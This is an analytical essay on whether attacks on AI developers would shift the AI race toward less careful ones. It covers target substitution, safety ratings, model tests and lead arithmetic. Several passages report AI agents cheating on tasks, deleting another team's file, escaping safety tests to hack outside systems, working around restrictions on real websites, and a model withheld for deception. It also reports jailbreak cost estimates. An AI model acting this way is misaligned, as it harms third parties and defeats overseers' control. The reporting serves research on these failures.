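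His examples do include sabotage of technology infrastructure in Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico and Chile. The Soufan Center (2025) describes how demonstrators in Nepal burned a data centre in Kathmandu, disrupting internet access across the country, although it was not an AI data centre. So people outside the West do attack technology, and Western researchers sometimes hear about it. The absence of Chinese cases is therefore slightly informative, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers are safe from attack.

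State involvement alone does not seem to protect a target from attack. The attackers in France chose facilities that supplied arms factories, which work for governments. This suggests that a country's openness may matter more than whether a company or the state runs the target. An AI programme run by a Western government might be more exposed than a private company in China, especially if its location and leaders were public.

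Common sense supports this part of the premise better than the list of attacks does. Most of the people the argument might persuade live in Western countries, and they can reach a company in their own country much more easily than one in China, where they may not speak the language and the police watch foreigners closely. So it is reasonable to believe that Western developers as a group are more exposed *to Western attackers*. The attacks so far give much less reason to believe that careful American developers are more exposed than careless ones.

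### How protection could move attacks elsewhere

A developer's exposure can also change as it responds to threats. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, paid $4 million last year to the firm that provides his personal security, double what it paid two years earlier, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*. The same article reports that major AI companies are hiring experts in national security and counterterrorism. This spending is small for companies of this size, so it is unlikely to affect the AI race directly. It may matter more by changing where attacks happen.

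Researchers on terrorism call this effect target substitution: protecting one kind of target moves some attacks to others. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler gave classic evidence of it in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993). They checked whether quarterly counts of different kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988 changed after governments introduced new defences. Hijackings fell when airports installed metal detectors, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell, but assassinations of officials outside them increased.

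Enders and Sandler explain this by assuming that an attacking group has limited money, time and members, and compares what each kind of attack would achieve with the resources it would take. If better protection makes one kind take more resources, the group may switch to an easier kind, or carry out fewer attacks altogether because its resources no longer go as far. Protecting only one target encourages switching, whereas protecting many at once leaves fewer easy alternatives and so should do more to reduce the total number of attacks.

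If the best-known AI companies keep improving their security, they will become less exposed, and the first premise will become less true of them. Some attacks may then move to people and organisations with less protection. If these targets have no part in building frontier models, attacking them would be just as wrong, but it would not change who leads the race, so the argument about careful developers would not apply. If they are smaller developers, the effect on safety will depend on how careful they are and whether they were close enough to the frontier to influence the race.

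It is unclear how much substitution to expect in attacks on AI developers. Enders and Sandler studied a period in which organised groups carried out attacks year after year, so a group that failed to reach one target could plan for another. The Vulkangruppe is somewhat like those groups. A lone attacker who is obsessed with one executive may give up if he cannot reach him, or the police may catch him on the first attempt. The man accused of attacking Altman's home allegedly went to the headquarters of Altman's company within an hour, not to another developer.

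Lubrano wants governments and companies to protect infrastructure and the people who represent technology. By Enders and Sandler's reasoning, this should divert fewer attacks to other targets than protecting executives alone. He also wants companies and politicians to engage with peaceful critics and take their concerns seriously, because he thinks dismissing or repressing them could push more people towards extremism. Unlike guarding one company, reducing the number of people who want to attack anyone would not put other targets at greater risk.

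## Whether the most exposed developers are the most careful

Western attackers can probably reach Western developers more easily than Chinese developers. The second premise is that the developers who are easier to reach are, on the whole, more careful. Nobody can observe care directly, so outsiders infer it from several kinds of evidence.

### How outsiders judge care

- **Safety frameworks** are documents in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. They show what a company has promised, which may differ from what it does.
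- **Outside evaluations** come closer to showing how a model behaves, but they cover only the models that testers can get hold of and the dangers they know how to measure.
- **Incident reports** describe what has gone wrong. A company that looks hard for failures and publishes them can seem worse than one that does neither.
- **Spending on safety** is mostly hidden, and companies that did disclose it could define it in different ways.
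- **Delayed releases** cost a company money and may cost it its position, so they are hard to fake. They are also rare, and outsiders often hear of them only if the company chooses to explain.

Safety-conscious developers are defined by what they spend on safety and the delays they accept for it, so spending and delay would be the most direct evidence of how careful a developer is. Most comparisons instead rely on frameworks, evaluations and incidents, because more written material is available about them.

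### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and how it treats whistleblowers, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered.

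Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas against a fixed standard. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

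| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
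| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three companies with the best grades are also the three that lead on capability, and they also ranked highest in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The order below them is less stable. In about half a year, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

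The six Western companies average 1.54 points and the three Chinese ones 0.74, which is consistent with the premise. But the Western scores run from 0.33 to 2.66, a range almost three times as wide as the gap between the averages. Two of the three companies with failing grades are Western, one American and one French. Being Western is therefore only weak evidence that a developer is careful. The index also leaves out Moonshot, the leading open-weight developer.

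A bigger problem is that the index relies mainly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that this makes it hard to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about its practices, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Some indicators directly reward openness, such as whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company could do neither and still test its models thoroughly.

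The "current harms" grades depend less on paperwork because they cover how models perform on safety tests and what harm they have reportedly done. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind here, and well above Meta. OpenAI leads Z.ai by at least 1.3 points in each of the other five areas. Much of that lead therefore concerns work that Z.ai has not documented, and outsiders can't tell how much of it Z.ai has done.

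Even the current harms grades are an imperfect comparison of how safe the models are. Reviewers marked OpenAI and Google DeepMind down for lawsuits over suicides and self-harm, and a chatbot with many users will attract more lawsuits than one with few.

### Tests of the models themselves

Two sets of tests from 2026 avoid some of these problems by measuring what models do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, compares the safeguards meant to stop four American models from helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable way past each model's safeguards.

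The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything the testers tried, and FAR.AI estimates that defeating them by the same approach would cost more than $14,000. The testers defeated the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment and believes other developers could match them with already public methods. If so, the results are indirect evidence of how much developers spend on safeguards, which is otherwise hard to see.

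The testing company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan tested each model on 25 scenarios and ran each scenario variant five times.

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8% to 19.5% of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

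These figures are less precise than they look. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but Faisal reports that its true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%. An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than the best of the Gemini 4 models. Google's newest models were also among the strongest on a separate test of whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack an agent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

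Anthropic and OpenAI do well in both sets of tests and xAI does badly, as in the index. Google comes third in the index, with a published framework and fairly detailed reports, but one of its models had weak safeguards and another had the highest cheating rate. Good documentation evidently doesn't guarantee that all of a company's models behave well.

The test results also don't divide clearly by country. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), open-weight models from the American company Nvidia and from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating, but two other American models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, were worse.

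### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

Government tests give the clearest support for the view that Chinese developers take less care. DeepSeek's R1-0528, for example, readily complied with malicious requests. In July 2026, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model from Moonshot. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It was much less capable at this work than the leading American models, which limited the damage it could do.

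Not all the results are bad. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American testing body CAISI, found a "mixed" picture for another Chinese model. Few tests have been published, and politics affects which ones appear. A former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department writes in Just Security that American testing of Chinese models has been slow and sporadic. He recalls that officials tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results sat unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated.

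Many Chinese developers also release their models' weights, which limits what they can do about misuse because they cannot withdraw the copies or watch how people use them. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that today's most advanced hacking abilities may soon become "accessible without the same safeguards". Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which keeps its weights private. But some American companies release weights too, and doing so lets independent researchers examine a model closely.

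The difference between the countries is clearest in safety frameworks, which none of the three Chinese companies in the index has published. The Future of Life Institute attributes these companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own initiative. Its reviewers described leaving the largest risks to government guidance as "complete passivity".

That criticism may be fair to the companies, but it matters less for the argument about attacks. If a law makes a developer test its models properly, the public is as safe as if the developer had chosen to run the same tests. China has binding national laws, local rules and technical standards for AI, and the institute gave its reviewers a summary of them so they would not mistake a lack of voluntary documents for a lack of rules. Reviewers also credited some Chinese companies for their own work. They thought Alibaba Cloud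 was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their users' intentions, and noted that Z.ai builds some safety research into its products.

The best counterexample is Moonshot, which gave up some capability to make its model less dangerous. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The method suits open weights because people who download a model can often train it out of refusing, but it is probably harder to restore knowledge that the model never learned.

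The sacrifice was modest, though. Kimi K3 had scored 33% on the same test, so even the trimmed model was far better at hacking than the one it replaced. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls Moonshot's account frank but notes that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. Moonshot published them on 4 November, less than two weeks after announcing the model. The episode shows that a Chinese developer will give up some performance for safety, although one decision can't show that Moonshot is as careful as Anthropic or OpenAI.

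### What outsiders can know about state programmes

Almost none of these methods works on a secret government programme. The index covers only companies, and independent testers can't test a model they have no access to. A government that hides its models can also hide its safety rules and its accidents.

Outsiders can sometimes see what governments ask of companies. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. American officials accuse DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of supporting the Chinese military, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny.

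Anthropic's dispute suggests that a military customer may want fewer limits than a careful company would set, but it reveals little about how thoroughly a government would test a powerful model of its own. A state programme has no product launch to hurry for and may guard its weights better than a company would. It might also cut corners out of fear of a rival state, with no customers, journalists or outside researchers able to object. There is no public record of how careful such programmes are, so the claim that one would be more careless than Anthropic or OpenAI rests on a general view of governments.

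### Whether the leaders' care is overstated

The premise holds only if the leading companies are more careful than their rivals, and critics say that much of their apparent care is public relations. Some of the index's own reviewers made this charge, including one who accused companies of "safety-washing", or promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

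The grades for existential safety fit this complaint. They rate a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and the best is a D+. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" and that they scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

Developers can also withdraw their promises easily. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Some of the new commitments depend on what competitors do, so a company may relax its own rules if its rivals have none. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had damaged safety frameworks across the industry. The same reviewers judged Anthropic's framework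 the most detailed, so even a detailed framework may not bind the company that wrote it.

Outside checks on the leaders have gaps too. OpenAI told the institute that external testing of one model finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes independent testers struggling with the pace of new models and the cost of the computing power to test them.

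In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a safety test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and broken into companies' systems. According to Huxiu's *Agent“越狱”的120小时，与一份“粗制滥造”的真相* (2026), OpenAI gave outside investigators only six days on site and a narrow remit, and the company's own report played down important facts.

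In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These incidents count against the idea that the leaders have their models under control, but they are weaker evidence that the leaders are less careful than others. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) describes how Moonshot's model similarly escaped during testing in Britain, causing no direct harm. A company that ran few tests and published nothing might have no incidents on record.

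People who worked at the leading companies have made some of the most serious accusations. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

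Robinson's criticism carries particular weight because the person in charge of writing a company's safety reports is well placed to know whether its conduct matches them. But the departures are better evidence of whether Anthropic and OpenAI are careful *enough* than of how careful they are compared with other developers. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and a company without such a team has few people who could resign in protest.

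On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If many left, the companies would lose the people who make them more careful than their rivals, and the second premise would become less true even without an attack. Bengio's advice makes sense if those people have little influence where they are. It contradicts the advice in the 2023 essay, which was that worried researchers shouldn't leave the field to colleagues who weren't worried.

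Critics also fault Anthropic's whole strategy, because its founders promised more care than OpenAI but created another competitor for it. Reviewers for the index described both companies as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Huxiu points out that Anthropic calls for slower development while releasing one flagship model after another. On this view, Anthropic may test each model more carefully than its rivals and still increase the danger by making everyone hurry.

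Anthropic has long answered that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This answer shares most of its assumptions with the argument about attacks, including that it matters who leads. Someone who rejects the answer as an excuse for building dangerous technology will also find the argument about attacks less convincing.

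### Evidence that the leaders accept delay

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the charge that developers' caution is public relations. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it after safety tests, as Huxiu also mentions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

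Unlike publishing a framework, this decision put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, because its rivals were releasing strong models that autumn. The disadvantage was probably small. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, two to seven weeks after the earlier model was due, depending on the planned date in October. Astra then had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in the time it gained, although a low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks doesn't rule out other kinds of deception.

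Anthropic, too, announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next large training run in November. Both companies have accepted delays of weeks, which is some evidence of the kind of care that matters here. No past decision shows whether either would accept a delay of many months with a rival about to overtake it. Less open developers may also have held back models without telling anyone.

### How strong the link is

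Expert grades and tests of the models, which have different weaknesses, provide fairly good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI take more care than xAI or DeepSeek. The evidence that Western developers as a group take more care than Chinese ones is weaker, because it relies heavily on published documents and the Western group includes some of the lowest-graded developers. Among Western developers, there is no good evidence that the more exposed ones take more care.

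Publicity may also make the link between exposure and care look stronger than it is. The warnings and safety reports that draw attention to a company also raise its safety ratings, so a company could be both more exposed and more highly rated than a quieter rival even if its models were no safer.

Publishing a safety plan has some value of its own, since outsiders can only criticise a plan they have read, and employees can hold managers to a promise the public knows about. But the argument about attacks depends on which developer is less likely to cause a disaster. FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's tests are better evidence of that than any framework, and they support a real difference between the best and worst models of 2026 in resisting misuse and following a task's rules.

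It is much harder to say how this difference would carry over to a system far more capable than people. A developer that works hard on today's safeguards may be more likely to notice that such a system is dangerous and stop, but it may also have no method that makes the system safe. Giving a careful developer a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a careless one 30% is a judgement about people and institutions that these tests can inform only slightly. The tests are just as consistent with chances of 35% and 30%, in which case a careless developer replacing a careful one as leader would lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 5 percentage points instead of 30.

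## How a setback at one developer changes who leads

The third premise is that harm to the exposed developers changes who leads, or by how much. Even if attacks did fall mostly on careful developers, careless ones would gain only if the delay were confined to the companies attacked. A company that loses two months may still lead afterwards, or its rivals may lose two months as well.

### The arithmetic of a delay

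Let g be the leader's lead over a particular rival and d the delay the leader suffers, both in months. The rival may slow down too, because it learns from the leader or copies it. Spillover, written σ (sigma), is the share of the leader's delay that the rival also suffers. The leader then finishes d months late and the rival finishes σd months late, so:

new lead = g − d(1 − σ)

Suppose the leader is 4 months ahead and a setback delays it by 1.5 months, with half of that delay spilling over to its rivals. The leader stays in front, but its lead shrinks by about three weeks, to 4 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 3.25 months.

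If the lead is only one month and the delay is three, again with half spilling over, the result is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. The negative result means that the former follower is now half a month ahead.

The leader loses its place whenever d is greater than g/(1 − σ). This table gives the delay, in months, at which that happens:

| Lead before the delay | No spillover | Half spills over | Three-quarters spills over |
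|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 28 |

In the earlier example, Alder was six months ahead of Birch, and a five-month setback with no spillover cut its lead to one month. Spillover can also be negative. If some of Alder's researchers moved to Birch and saved it a month, σ would be −0.2 and the two companies would finish at the same time.

The formula treats spillover as fixed, but a company that has been copying its rival has nothing left to copy once it catches up, so it will probably slow down. The formula therefore tends to exaggerate how far ahead a former follower would get. The value used for d should be the delay in reaching the next capability, which can be much shorter than the interruption that caused it.

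### How far apart the developers are

The gaps between the leading American companies are small and change often. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on 23 October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, also in *The Epoch Brief*.

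It is hard to convert those eight points into months. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point lead is about seven months. But recent progress has been so fast that the lead could be much shorter. Raschka's dates imply that Fable 5.1 came out on about 1 September, so Anthropic went from 166 to 174 in around ten weeks. Google had matched Fable 5.1 within eight weeks of its release.

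*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The size of the Chinese gap depends heavily on what one measures and when. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Raschka's count for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is much shorter, at 93 days as of 3 December. The model was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the count keeps rising until somebody releases a better open-weight model. On their own release days, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek's R1 was 130.

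Open-weight models are further behind at hacking. The best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. This gap is more relevant for someone who fears a cyberattack.

The overall gap between open and closed models may be shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But few trends in AI have stayed that steady,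 and Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has a motive to present them favourably.

Compared with the table, these figures suggest that a delay of a month or two could easily put an American leader behind another American company. Falling behind a Chinese company would usually take a delay of at least three months, and a longer one if there is any spillover.

### The next in line

The lead passes to the next developer, which may also be careful. Suppose a third developer, Cedar, is as careful as Alder and expects to finish in March 2028, two months after Alder and four months before Birch. An attack then delays Alder by five months, to June. Cedar now finishes first, runs the same four months of tests that Alder had planned, and releases its model in July, about when Birch finishes building its own.

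Because of Cedar, the attack cuts the careful side's lead over Birch from six months to four instead of to one. The lead would stay at four months even if Alder never finished.

The industry in December 2026 looks more like the example with Cedar. The companies just behind Anthropic are OpenAI and Google, both of which have safety teams. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic's overall score was only 0.38 points above OpenAI's but 2.01 points above xAI's. If Anthropic fell behind, the most likely result would be a slightly less careful leader.

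This protection is not permanent. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that a day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That put a Chinese company with open weights ahead of Google on that measure. By 1 September, according to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places and open models the next four.

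An attack on Alder could also slow Cedar, because frightened staff there might leave. If Alder and Cedar each lost two months and Birch lost none, the careful side's lead over Birch would fall from six months to four. If each lost seven, Birch would finish first. The argument is strongest if an attack on one careful company disrupts all of them but not the careless ones. Fear might well spread among companies in the same city whose employees know each other, but it is less clear why it would affect only the careful ones.

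### Three interruptions without violence

Anthropic had three nonviolent setbacks in 2026, which give some idea of how much an interruption changes the ranking of the leading companies.

Anthropic's first setback was losing its Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. Any company that took over the work gained revenue and a closer relationship with the military. But Anthropic certainly remained among the leading developers, and it did not become marginal even in national security. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described its models as increasingly central to American security. Some observers think the refusal helped the company more than it hurt, because it made Anthropic look trustworthy, but that is only an impression.

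Government action caused the second interruption too. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days. Rivals had a chance to win its customers in the meantime, although OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

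Any gain in sales did not lead to a lasting advantage in capability. About two weeks after the order ended, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the two highest-rated models on the Artificial Analysis index. By about 1 September, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, the first public proprietary model to reach the score that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched two months later.

One reason may be that when a company loses customers, its researchers can still use its models to speed up work on the next one. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in April, but its own staff were already using it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March survey of 130 research employees, in which the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with the model as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

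The third interruption was voluntary. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

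The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, produced a much smaller estimate. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the training run can use what the researchers have learned by the time it starts.

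Lifland compares this with a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. He expects that keeping to it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Repeating a 14-day wait for each model thus has a larger effect than a single six-week pause, because it slows the research itself.

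A six-week interruption does not necessarily mean that d is six weeks. If d were two or three days, even a one-month lead would hardly change. But the estimate comes from a model of future AI progress that nobody can yet check, and it concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive rather than Anthropic's place in the rankings. Six weeks could still give a rival time to release a better product and hold first place for a while.

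Nobody had visibly gained from the delay by early December. Claude Fable 5.2 still had the highest score among proprietary models on 3 December, but the delay was only weeks old and would mainly affect the next model. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished a training run and been about to spend time refining the result anyway. Another thought OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had delayed it by about as long, which would leave the two companies as far apart as before.

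All three cases suggest that a leading developer can absorb an interruption of a few weeks, but they are a poor guide to the effects of violence. Anthropic could choose when to delay training and plan around it, whereas an attack would come without warning. None of the three interruptions killed or injured anyone, destroyed equipment or frightened researchers into leaving. Losing a few hard-to-replace people might delay the company far more than going 19 days without two products.

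### Whether slowing the leader slows everyone

Someone who wants AI to slow down could object that followers depend on leaders, so a setback for the leaders delays everyone. In that case, σ in the formula would be close to 1. An attack would slow the field down without helping careless developers, and the third premise would be false.

Amodei (2026) provides some support for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the training delay, where he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". This is awkward for the head of a leading AI company to say, which makes it more believable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues more sharply that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces others to race too. If he is right, rivals might relax a little when Anthropic slows down, even if they never copy anything from it.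 They might also see a chance to overtake it and work harder.

A more direct route is copying through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can be much cheaper than working out how to produce such outputs independently. The reader who commented on OpenAI's delay also believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation significantly harder for Chinese companies, and that these companies have started to fall behind as a result. If so, Chinese progress used to depend partly on American models and now depends on them less.

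The measurements do not support this story. Mozilla's doubling times show open models improving faster than closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also closer to the leaders at its November release than Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's R1 were at theirs, by Raschka's dates. Even if the gap had widened, distillation would not be the only possible cause. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which could hold Chinese developers back whether or not they use distillation.

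The same shortage can support the opposite conclusion. Developers with so little computing power have stayed within months of the leaders, which is easier to explain if they get some help from the leaders' work. But they may just be very efficient.

Kimi K3 is some evidence that Chinese developers can do a lot on their own. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and copying another model's answers does not supply the chips or engineering needed to train a model that large. Moonshot also reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests. Moonshot had little time to learn from Fable 5, which by Raschka's dates came out around 9 June, only five weeks before Kimi K3 was announced. But Moonshot chose the tests, and it could have learned from older American models.

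Published research is another source of spillover, since a paper that describes a better training method helps everyone who reads it. A working product also shows rivals what is possible. This spillover may be shrinking, because outsiders can copy less of a leader's progress when more of it comes from the leader's own unreleased models. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, and AI increasingly runs the company's experiments as well.

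Anthropic does not believe that spillover is complete. It writes that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", and that a slowdown which let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, which is its reason for not pausing alone. This claim and Amodei's admission that leaders speed up the field can both be true if σ is between 0 and 1, but the public evidence does not allow a more exact figure.

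Spillover also differs from one follower to another, so a single figure makes little sense. OpenAI and Google have their own research staff and large supplies of computing power, and they are only weeks or a few months behind. They need to copy little of Anthropic's public work, so σ is probably low for them. A developer six months behind can learn much more from the leaders, so its σ may be higher. The objection is therefore weakest for the companies most likely to take over the lead.

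Having several leaders also limits how much a distant follower would slow down. If Moonshot learns from American models and Anthropic stops for three months, it can learn from OpenAI's and Google's instead. Its progress would slow sharply only if all its sources stopped at once. So a setback at one company probably wouldn't slow the whole field much or put a careless developer in front.

Safety research at one developer can also benefit others. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that other companies will adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and he says that rivals become much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. If this influence is real, a setback at Anthropic could make other developers less careful, even if the ranking stayed the same. This effect could be larger than that of losing a few weeks' lead, but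 the main evidence for it is Amodei's own account.

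## Why a smaller lead could mean less safety

The fourth premise is that a disaster is more likely if the leader is less careful, or if a careful leader has a smaller lead. The best-known mathematical support comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). *Racing to the Precipice* describes a race in which every team would prefer to be safe but cuts its precautions for fear of losing.

### The race model

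Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

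Suppose there are two teams, Alder and Birch, and each knows the other's capability. Alder is ahead by Δ (delta). In earlier examples Alder was the more careful company, but here the two teams want exactly the same things. Alder can work out how safe it can afford to be as follows:

1. Suppose Alder chooses safety level s. To win, Birch must make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety level has to be just below s − Δ.
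2. If Birch does this, its project succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it.
3. If Birch lets Alder win, Alder succeeds with probability s and Birch then gets 1 − e. Losing is therefore worth s(1 − e) to Birch.
4. Birch is indifferent between the two when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = Δ/e.

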